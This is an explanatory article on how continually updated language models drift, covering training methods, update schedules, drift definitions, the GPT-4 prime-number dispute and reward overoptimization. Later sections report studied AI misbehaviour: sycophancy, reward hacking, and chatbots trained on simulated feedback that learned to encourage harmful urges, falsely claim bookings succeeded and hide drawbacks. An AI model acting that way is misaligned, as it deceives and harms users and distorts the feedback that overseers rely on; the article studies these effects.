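# Measuring drift and its prevention in continually updated AI systems

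## How a released model keeps changing

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, and their developers keep changing them after release. They retrain the model, reword the instructions it receives and rewrite the software around it, often without changing the product's name. Drift is a change in a model's behaviour from a named earlier version, measured in a stated way on a stated set of inputs. Developers intend some of these changes but not others, and both kinds can result from a feedback loop, in which people's reactions to a model's outputs help to train its next version.

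### Weights, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A model's response to a given text depends mostly on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how probable each possible next word is. During pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. The resulting model can continue a text but, as Chen, Sun and colleagues note in *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, it cannot yet follow instructions or hold a conversation. Fine-tuning adds these abilities through further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually instructions paired with good answers. At any point, the developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

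In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying examples. Each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a second model, the reward model, which is trained on people's preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer uses many such choices to train the reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's answers during training, because there are too many for people to grade.

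Left alone, this process can push a model a long way from sensible text in pursuit of a higher score. So developers usually subtract a penalty, and the quantity that training tries to raise becomes:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers, and β sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away. Chen and colleagues describe a related method, called clipping, which removes the gain from making an answer much more or less probable than it was just before the update. Clipping restrains each update separately, whereas the penalty depends on the total distance from a starting point that the developer picks. If the developer begins every round from the latest checkpoint, neither method keeps this year's model close to last year's.

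In practice, the reward combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of those used for ChatGPT: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. How these signals are weighted shapes the resulting model, so a developer can change its behaviour by giving one signal more weight, without any new data.

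### Three update schedules

Developers update most language models by occasionally releasing new versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so a thumbs-up has no immediate effect, though the developer may keep it for a later round of training.

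Model releases have become more frequent. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most providers released a new model every few months. A year later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol a week apart, according to *Last Week in AI #345* (2026). Developers also retrain models without renaming them. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a change to the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, thirteen days after the company announced that model.

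Frequent updates from live use are rarer. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain of Cursor, which makes a code editor, describe Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains Tab on which suggestions people accept, and needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported a similar loop for Composer, a larger coding model, with a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. (By November 2026 the models menu on Cursor's home page listed Grok and not Composer, so the March account may no longer describe what the company serves.) With updates this frequent, each request still goes to a fixed checkpoint, but testers have only a few hours to examine it.

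Some models' weights change during use. Derehag (2026) built a small system of this sort in *Online Learning for LLMs*. It answers a question, keeps the intermediate results in memory, and immediately uses them to update an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the main model. Reusing the results cut processing time by about a third but required roughly five times the peak memory on the serving machine. The trial covered only six recorded interactions and a model with 1.5 billion weights, so it is an engineering result and does not measure behaviour over months. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that update their own weights while the file they ship as stays the same, so an auditor who compared that file with last month's copy would find no difference.

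For language models, this last schedule still seems to be at the research stage. S&P Global observed in early 2026 that most deployed generative systems do not update their weights while answering, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January that continual learning at scale had not reached the most capable models. Other kinds of model are further along. Educative, a site for programming courses, describes Google's ad-ranking system as adapting to new search trends within minutes. Gradient Flow guesses in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* that routine weight updates will first become common where volume is high and feedback is clear. Code completion fits that description, which may be why Cursor adopted them early.

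### Changes that leave the weights alone

When users notice that a model has become worse, often nobody has retrained it, though users tend to assume somebody has. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained for weeks about declining quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model's weights, and Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, likewise wrote that the models themselves were not to blame.

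On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering. It restored the setting on April 7 after users objected. Anthropic also meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug kept clearing it at every turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The third change was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The line limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. When it later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the line.

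Stored memory and retrieved documents change the text a model receives rather than its weights. When an assistant recalls a user's name, software has fetched a note from a database and added it to that text. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to a web link or a file attachment. This kind of change is easy to undo by deleting the note, whereas there is no reliable way to remove a single learned behavior from a model's weights.

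The serving software, which spreads the model over many chips and picks each word from the model's probabilities, can also change the answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how faults in this software degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how the company balanced traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the damage, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake.

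In both episodes, comparing answers could have revealed that they were getting worse but not why, and comparing weights would have found nothing. A safeguard built into training cannot prevent changes made through any of these routes. The term "continual learning" also doesn't make clear what is changing. Arize's *8 continual learning tools for AI agents*, a vendor's guide, uses it for a process that may alter prompts, memory or routing without changing any weights.

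The causes of change also overlap. In April 2025, GPT-4o became markedly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Within about 48 hours, users could have encountered the new weights with the old prompt, the new weights with a revised prompt, and the old weights, all under the same name.

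### One cycle of a coding assistant

Pilcrow, an invented coding assistant, works much as Cursor Tab does. It shows a programmer a suggested line in grey, and if she doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, the editor logs a rejection. The ten-second rule comes from a real system, an open-source imitation of Cursor's loop described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*. The log entry is the same whether the line was wrong or her phone rang. Behaviour can already begin to shift unnoticed at this stage. If an engineer cuts the limit to five seconds, the editor will log rejections from slow readers who haven't finished reading long suggestions, and training will tend to make suggestions shorter.

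Written replies carry more information than a key press but are no easier to interpret. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses follow-up messages as training signals because they may show that an answer was wrong or ignored an instruction. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) warns that one reply may imply several changes, each suited to different tasks, or may provide no reliable basis for a lasting change.

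Pilcrow's software then turns the logged rejection into a numerical reward. In the simplified scheme that Jackson and colleagues give, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above one in four. The formula doesn't account for security, so a database query that lets an attacker in earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it, the same as a safe one.

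The training algorithm then pools this rejection with many other reactions and adjusts the weights. Because the same weights serve every task, a batch of mostly web code can change how Pilcrow handles accounting software, even if the batch contains none. In severe cases, a model sharply loses earlier abilities while training on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that cautious behaviour isn't protected either, because the weights behind it are not separated from those behind useful suggestions.

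Pilcrow's maker runs tests before release, but they can find only the problems somebody thought to test for. Before its April 2025 update, OpenAI got good results from its checks and from a trial with a small group of users, but it had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway because the numbers were good.

Releasing a model alongside other changes makes it harder to identify what caused a shift in behavior. Anthropic shipped its unsuccessful length limit at the same time as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. If Pilcrow's maker had done the same, a programmer who noticed terser help on Thursday could not have told whether the new weights or the new prompt was responsible.

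Users may find it hard to notice even a successful update. Cursor's retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If both models had the same number of occasions to suggest something, users accepted about 1% more suggestions than before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from withholding suggestions, as Cursor intended. Programmers do not notice a suggestion that the editor never shows, even if it would have been useful.

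The new checkpoint then goes to users, and their reactions to it become the next batch. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) studies a similar loop and predicts a "virtuous cycle" in which better models produce better data. The same cycle can also carry a fault forward. Where Pilcrow has stopped making suggestions, it collects no acceptances, so the data would contain little to reverse the change unless training keeps enough randomness for Pilcrow to try again. Small changes also add up. One checkpoint every two hours makes 84 in a week. Suppose Pilcrow's habit of writing safe database queries weakens by half a percent at each one, too little for a routine test to detect. By the end of the week, about a third of the habit is gone, even though every checkpoint passed a comparison with the one before.

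### "Our feedback loop prevents drift"

If Pilcrow's maker published that sentence, a reader should ask which kind of drift it refers to, because acceptance rates can hold steady while the accepted code becomes less secure. The reader should also ask how the company measured drift. If it used the acceptance rate, a good figure was to be expected whatever else had changed, because the loop trains the model to raise that rate.

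A small test can miss drift. If one answer in twenty had changed for the worse, a test on fifty randomly chosen prompts would miss every such answer about one time in thirteen. Yesterday's checkpoint is a much easier standard than the version the company tested at launch, and neither comparison shows that the loop prevented drift. To show that, the company would need to compare Pilcrow with a copy that went through the same updates without the loop, since the behaviour might have stayed the same anyway. If the company picked the prompts, scored the answers and sells the product, the reader has only its word for the result and should ask whether anyone else has tested the version that programmers are using now.

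## What counts as drift

The statement "Pilcrow has drifted" is too vague to check. A checkable version would be: "Between the 1 March release and the version serving users on 1 June, the share of suggested database queries that were safe fell from 96% to 91% on the same 2,000 half-finished files." This version specifies the behaviour that changed, a reference version (the fixed earlier version used as the baseline), a set of inputs, a measure and a period. Changing any of these can change whether we find drift. For example, Pilcrow may have drifted on database queries but not on web pages.

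In symbols:

drift = average over x in S of [m(M₁, x) − m(M₀, x)]

M₀ is the reference version, M₁ is the later one, S is the set of inputs, and m(M, x) is the measure's score for model M's answer to input x. The formula compares two moments and leaves out any changes between them, which is why the period matters. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), a paper on streaming data, sets one time limit for calling a change abrupt and another for calling it a "blip", a departure that soon reverses. The worst hour of Anthropic's misrouting fault was such a blip, and a comparison of monthly snapshots could easily have missed it.

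### Inputs, correct answers, models and judges

In older work on machine learning, "drift" usually meant a change in the data. The typical system was a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and it stayed the same while the world around it moved. Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. The probability of meeting a given pair is then

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

where P(x) is how common the input is and P(y | x) is the chance that y is the right answer to it. Either factor can change.

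In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for a given input does not. Formally, P₁(x) ≠ P₀(x), while P(y | x) stays the same. *CheXstray* (2022), a paper on monitoring medical imaging software, gives the example of a hospital that updates its scanners. The images look different, but a given image still calls for the same diagnosis.

In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, so P₁(y | x) ≠ P₀(y | x). *CheXstray* gives the example of a model trained to read chest X-rays before COVID-19 existed. The same shadow on a lung could later indicate COVID-19, which was not among the categories the model had learned.

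A model's behaviour has drifted when two versions, M₀ and M₁, differ in how likely they are to give some answer a to the same input x, that is, when P(a | x, M₁) ≠ P(a | x, M₀). If Pilcrow completed a certain half-written function with three lines in March and completes it with one line in June, its behaviour has drifted, even though programmers still type the same things and the three lines would still work.

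Writers on drift have never settled the vocabulary. *Frouros* (2022), a software library for detecting drift, uses "concept drift" only for a change in P(y | x). *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) and *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) use it for any change in P(x, y), which includes covariate shift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) dates the first attempt to standardise the terms to 2012 and notes that new ones have kept appearing since. The differences matter to anyone buying a "drift detector", because a product that monitors only P(x) would raise no alarm if Pilcrow's maker replaced the model overnight.

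Forgetting is behavioural drift in one direction, the loss of something the reference version could do. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) measures it question by question. An answer that goes from right to wrong counts as forgetting, and one that goes from wrong to right counts as backward transfer, which Chen and colleagues, in their survey of continual learning, describe as improvement on old tasks through learning new ones. Lucky guesses muddy both counts. On a quiz with k options per question, the paper estimates the share of questions that flip from right to wrong by chance as

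(share wrong before ÷ (k − 1)) × share wrong after

The first term estimates how many of the original right answers were guesses. For a model that scores 60% both times on a four-option quiz, the formula gives (0.4 ÷ 3) × 0.4, so about 5% of questions would appear forgotten even if the model had forgotten nothing.

Criteria drift happens when the people scoring a model's answers change how they grade, so the same answer can get a different grade later. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching nine practitioners grade a model that picked out named entities from tweets. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to pass those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Others added criteria when they met a new kind of bad answer.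 Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have made the criteria settle, because the graders were adapting them to whatever the model produced. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar behaviour and raises the question of whether it is a genuine change of standards or only a reaction to the particular outputs being graded.

### How much real prompts change

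In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured covariate shift in what people ask chatbots. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 and shared in return for free access. From it they built 192 pairings of training prompts with test prompts. The training prompts came from an earlier period than the test prompts in 64 pairings, from a different group of users in 56, and from a different place in 72.

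Seegmiller and Preum compared sets of prompts mainly with MAUVE, a method that converts texts to numbers representing their content, groups similar texts and measures how far two sets fill the same groups. Scores run from 0 (no overlap) to 1. Random samples from the same collection scored 0.96, which is the score to expect when nothing has shifted. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, those from different user groups 0.61 and those from different places 0.05. Seegmiller and Preum also read 30 pairs from different periods and found that later prompts tended to be longer and more specific about format. For example, a user in the fourth month asked for sentences using the word "impartial", while a user in the ninth set out rules for writing prompts for an image generator.

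They then tested whether the shift hurts performance by fine-tuning three fairly small models on each training set and comparing each with an "oracle", a copy trained on prompts from the same period, group or place as the test. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract is the share of these comparisons that the model with mismatched training lost, not a 73% fall in quality. For prompts separated by time, that model lost 44% and won 37%, so the oracle had a modest edge, winning about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner. Some of that edge may come from the training answers rather than the prompts, because several OpenAI models wrote WildChat's answers and the later data may contain better ones.

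The results for user groups and places are far more lopsided, with losses of 87% and 88% and wins of 2% or less. It seems unlikely that a chatbot trained on Californian prompts would perform that badly in Tokyo.

Two features of the data may help explain the gap. Seegmiller and Preum kept only English prompts, yet their sample prompt from Paris is in French, so language may account for some of the difference between places. Heavy users also tend to send many variants of one template, so an oracle could have trained on near-copies of its test prompts.

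None of the LENS models changed after fine-tuning, so none drifted in the sense used here. A company could truthfully say its model had not drifted even as the model suited its users less and less. Retraining on recent prompts might make the model suit them better, but it would also change the model.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known argument about drift concerns two versions of GPT-4. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to OpenAI's March and June snapshots of the model. In the first version of the study, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy appeared to fall sharply between the snapshots. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers (products of smaller numbers), they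 found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". This change in the model's usual guess looked like a large decline because the test used only primes, and would have looked like a large improvement if it had used only composites.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. The table gives their revised results for GPT-4 separately for primes and composites.

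| Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes identified correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites identified correctly | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed its tests as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% |

The fall from 84% to 51% is therefore the average of a 95-point fall and a 29-point rise. The 84% score also doesn't show that the March version could test for primes. A rule that looks only at the last digit, answering "composite" for even numbers and multiples of five and "prime" for everything else, would also score 84% between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of the test. It would get every prime and about 67% of composites right. The March version may not have followed this rule. The calculation also helps reconcile the two sets of results, because Narayanan and Kapoor ruled out such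 shortcuts by excluding composites with any factor below 30, which left only about 5% of the composites in the range.

The coding test consisted of 50 easy problems, with instructions to return "the code only". In June, GPT-4 added formatting marks around its code, and the website that ran the tests rejected those answers. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the study never checked whether the code was correct, and so penalized the model for formatting meant to be helpful. With the extra text removed, the June version solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version. The marks were still a problem for anyone whose software passed GPT-4's replies directly to another program. On a task that involved searching Wikipedia through an automated tool, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, partly because the March version had often formatted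 its replies in a way the tool could not read.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a change in GPT-4's behaviour from a loss of capability. They define a capability as something a model can do, whether or not a particular prompt brings it out. They argue that models acquire capabilities in pre-training, which developers do not repeat, and that fine-tuning mostly changes which ones show. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, and the code results support them. On the prime-number test, there was little sign that GPT-4 had the ability in the first place. They noticed that the March version would list the divisors it needed to try and then state, without dividing, that none of them divided the number.

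A harder case is counting "happy numbers", a task that Chen, Zaharia and Zou added in the revision (a number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits leads to 1). When asked to work step by step, GPT-4 scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. Without that request it scored only 27% in March, so asking for steps helped a great deal then, but it barely helped in June. GPT-4 may have lost the skill, or only the habit of writing out the steps. A prompt that restored the March score would show that the skill remained, but failing to find one would not prove that none exists. Fine-tuning usually hides abilities rather than removing them, but it can also destroy them, as catastrophic forgetting shows. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou called it very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

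More recent models raise the same question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's answers in June and August under one unchanged model name. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in all runs in the later set-up. The paper describes this as a change of policy that need not involve capability. In a small manual trial of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) again found explanatory text when the prompt had asked only for code. One database function passed every test on one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that a silent change to the servers may be the cause, though a single failure could also be chance.

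### Awkward cases for the definition

Chance variation is not drift as defined here, because it needs no second version. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses the word differently. It ran the same prompts 20 or 30 times through two models and called the variation between runs "baseline behavioural drift". The quantity is worth knowing, since a change between versions means little if it is no larger than the change between two runs of one version. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey twice, the March version disagreed with itself on 2.8% of questions and the June version on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of its opinions changed. (Statistical tests for such comparisons come later.)

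Drift includes intended improvements, so the term implies no criticism. For example, when Cursor retrained Tab to make fewer suggestions, the model's behaviour changed as intended, and that change counts as drift.

Opposite changes can cancel. Suppose an update fixes Pilcrow's answers to 100 prompts out of 1,000 and breaks its answers to another 100. The average score has not moved, yet a fifth of the answers have changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, avoids this by counting disagreements:

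disagreement = share of inputs x for which g₀(x) ≠ g₁(x)

where g(x) is the kind of outcome a version chooses, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. This has a blind spot of its own, as *RADE* acknowledges: if both versions answer and one of them answers wrongly, the outcomes match. Averaging across different traits causes the same trouble as averaging across prompts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, deliberately trained models on harmful advice and tested them on seven aspects of alignment. In a preliminary run the overall score did not move, although two of the seven had clearly shifted. A drift report should therefore give separate results for each behaviour and say how many individual answers changed.

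Sometimes people's standards change while the model stays the same. Willison (2023) thought complaints about GPT-4 were more likely to have arisen because the novelty had worn off and users were seeing more of its flaws. Having people rate the same item twice can help to separate changes in their standards from changes in the model. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Without telling them, the team included the same human-written idea in both rounds. Its average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. That interval includes zero, so despite the paper's title, the study gives better evidence that ratings are unsteady than that standards rose or fell. Between rounds, the team had tuned its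 idea-selecting system to the first set of ratings. The system's apparent improvement disappeared once they subtracted each researcher's change on the repeated idea.

Test sets can change too. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) recommends adding each newly discovered failure to the test set as developers refine a model's instructions. This is a sensible way to build a product, but if Pilcrow's maker scores the March version on the March test and the June version on a harder June test, the difference between the scores is not drift. To measure drift, the company has to keep the March version and run it on the June test as well.

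### Does drift have to be harmful?

Some researchers use "drift" only for deterioration. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) defines model drift as a decline in performance caused by changing data, and treats shifts that don't affect performance as benign. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) counts only unforeseeable changes, so hotter weather every summer is not drift. By contrast, *RADE* states that a nonzero disagreement "is not itself a failure", and Kaplan counts any change in a model's stable tendencies as drift.

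There are good practical reasons to prefer the narrow meaning. Developers update models in order to change them, and people will soon ignore warnings that appear after every change. Under the broad meaning, a model that its developer never updates also shows no drift, even if it has a dangerous bug.

People with different interests will disagree about what counts as harm. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March 2023 and 22.1% in June. A user who thinks chatbots should keep out of politics would call that an improvement, while a researcher using GPT-4 to simulate survey respondents would call it a failure. *Changing Tunes*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed broadly neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a new version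 came out. Whether that was a loss of balance or a correction depends on where one thinks the political centre is, but two auditors with opposite politics could still agree on how far the answers had moved.

The broad definition is better for measurement because it lets people establish the size of a change before they argue about whether the change is good. It also stops a developer from denying that drift occurred by calling each change an improvement. People can then use "unwanted drift" for changes they object to, provided they say who doesn't want the change and by what standard. Under this definition, no developer can keep updating a model and also prevent all drift. If Pilcrow's maker wants to claim prevention, it has to name the behaviours that should stay the same, such as writing safe database queries, and say how much change it would accept.

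## How training on human feedback can cause drift

If Pilcrow's maker wants some behaviours to stay the same, it has to know what its training optimises. It wants Pilcrow to be useful, but it trains on how often programmers press Tab, because it can count that. A chatbot's developer may count thumbs-up clicks, or use a reward model's prediction of which answer people would pick. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Training raises the proxy, and any behaviour that the proxy ignores or wrongly rewards can change.

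A reward model's scores can differ from what is good for people for two reasons. First, people sometimes approve of an answer that does them no good, because it flatters them or because they can't see the mistake in it. Second, the reward model can wrongly predict what people would approve of, since it has learned from a limited number of their choices. More ratings will improve the model's predictions, but they won't correct ratings that were already misguided.

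### When the score rises and quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training optimizes too heavily for a reward model's score. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the large model's choices, selected answers by proxy score, and checked those answers against the gold score. In the simplest method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern more slowly.

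For best-of-n, a short formula fitted the results:

gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the distance from the starting model, which developers penalise during training. The number a reflects how much real improvement the proxy brings at first, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The gain peaks at d = a ÷ (2b) and falls to zero at d = a ÷ b. A developer that trains to twice the best value of d therefore ends up with a model that behaves differently and has a much higher proxy score, but is no better than the starting model.

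Random errors in the proxy would waste some of the training effort, but under ordinary assumptions they would not make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores well after extra length has stopped helping. The distance penalty did not fix this in their experiments. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

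They left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer for a simplified mathematical model and test it with another simulated rater:

best achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons people have made between answers, and K is the trained model's distance from the starting model. Once K passes roughly log M, training further brings no more real improvement and may make the model worse. Logarithms grow very slowly, and √(log M) rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range in the experiments. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), so the slow growth is more certain than the exact curve. With either curve, a company that collects ten times as much feedback can't safely train ten times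 as far from the starting model.

A flawed proxy doesn't always do harm. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that scores every answer exactly two points too high still ranks them all correctly. The damage depends on which answers the errors favour. (Reward hacking, which Cursor has reported in its own live loop, is a case where the errors favour a particular trick.)

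### Why agreement earns reward

Errors that favour agreement lead to sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a user states a false belief, a lightly trained model will agree more often if answers that agree earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase agreement.

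Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer higher than every correcting one by an amount equal to β, the strength of the distance penalty. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7, so the model now agrees 40% of the time. If the developer starts the next round from this checkpoint and the reward gap stays the same, agreement rises to 65%, and after a third round to 83%. Agreement keeps rising even though the raters' preferences haven't changed, because each round's penalty measures distance only from that round's starting checkpoint. A model that never agreed with the belief would have stayed at zero, because this kind of training only reweights answers that the model already gives.

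Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are. They added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions, then used publicly available reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 correct answers for each question. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A developer could run this check before training to learn which way the model is likely to drift.

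Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the mistake in the question will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. This conjecture is especially relevant to live feedback, where the person who asked is nearly always the person who rates.

Experiments with people show that sycophancy can win approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version were afterwards more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In *Sycophantic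 AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Flattery may raise user ratings only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and had people discuss policy or improve an email with it. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, a version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the default version 59.6% and a heavily sycophantic one 8.7%. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated the heavily sycophantic version no better than the default. This suggests that training on ratings would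 make a model's existing sycophancy hard to remove but would not keep increasing it. However, each version had only about 50 users per task, so the study could have missed a small ratings advantage for the heavily sycophantic version, and repeated training can amplify small advantages.

### The next round of ratings

After an update, the next ratings come from people who have been using the changed model, and some of them may judge differently as a result. Cheng's participants, for instance, were more confident in themselves after one flattering conversation, which might make a later correction feel more unfair. The experiment did not follow them through further rounds of training, so this is a guess.

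The mix of raters can change even if no individual's preferences do. Suppose that half of 1,000 users like flattery and half dislike it. After each flattering update, 10% of the remaining users who dislike flattery leave, along with 5% of those who like it. After ten updates, about 63% of the remaining users like flattery. If ratings rise as a result, a developer who looks only at them could conclude that the model is improving.

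Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated training directly, though with a simulated rater whose tastes never changed. Over four rounds, they collected new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. The best results came from keeping all the old preference data and restarting each round from the original model. When they continued from the latest checkpoint instead, models that had gone wrong early recovered badly, and in the third and fourth rounds the average gold score never rose above zero. (Alignment collapse, a more drastic failure that researchers have described in repeated training, comes later.)

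The experiment therefore shows the benefit of fresh ratings without the risk that the raters have changed. It also shows that the starting point of each round matters. Going back to the beginning each time would be awkward in a loop like Pilcrow's, which produces a new checkpoint every two hours.

### Chatbots trained to please simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) built a full loop of this kind in four settings and looked for behaviour worse than flattery.

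| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Describes an urge, such as gambling, theft or drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a ticket or table, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of going |
| Action-advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
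| Political-questions | Reveals a political leaning | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these settings. Another played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual examples labelled good or bad and doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. They repeated this until the ratings levelled off, then examined the highest-rated checkpoint because a developer would probably have chosen it.

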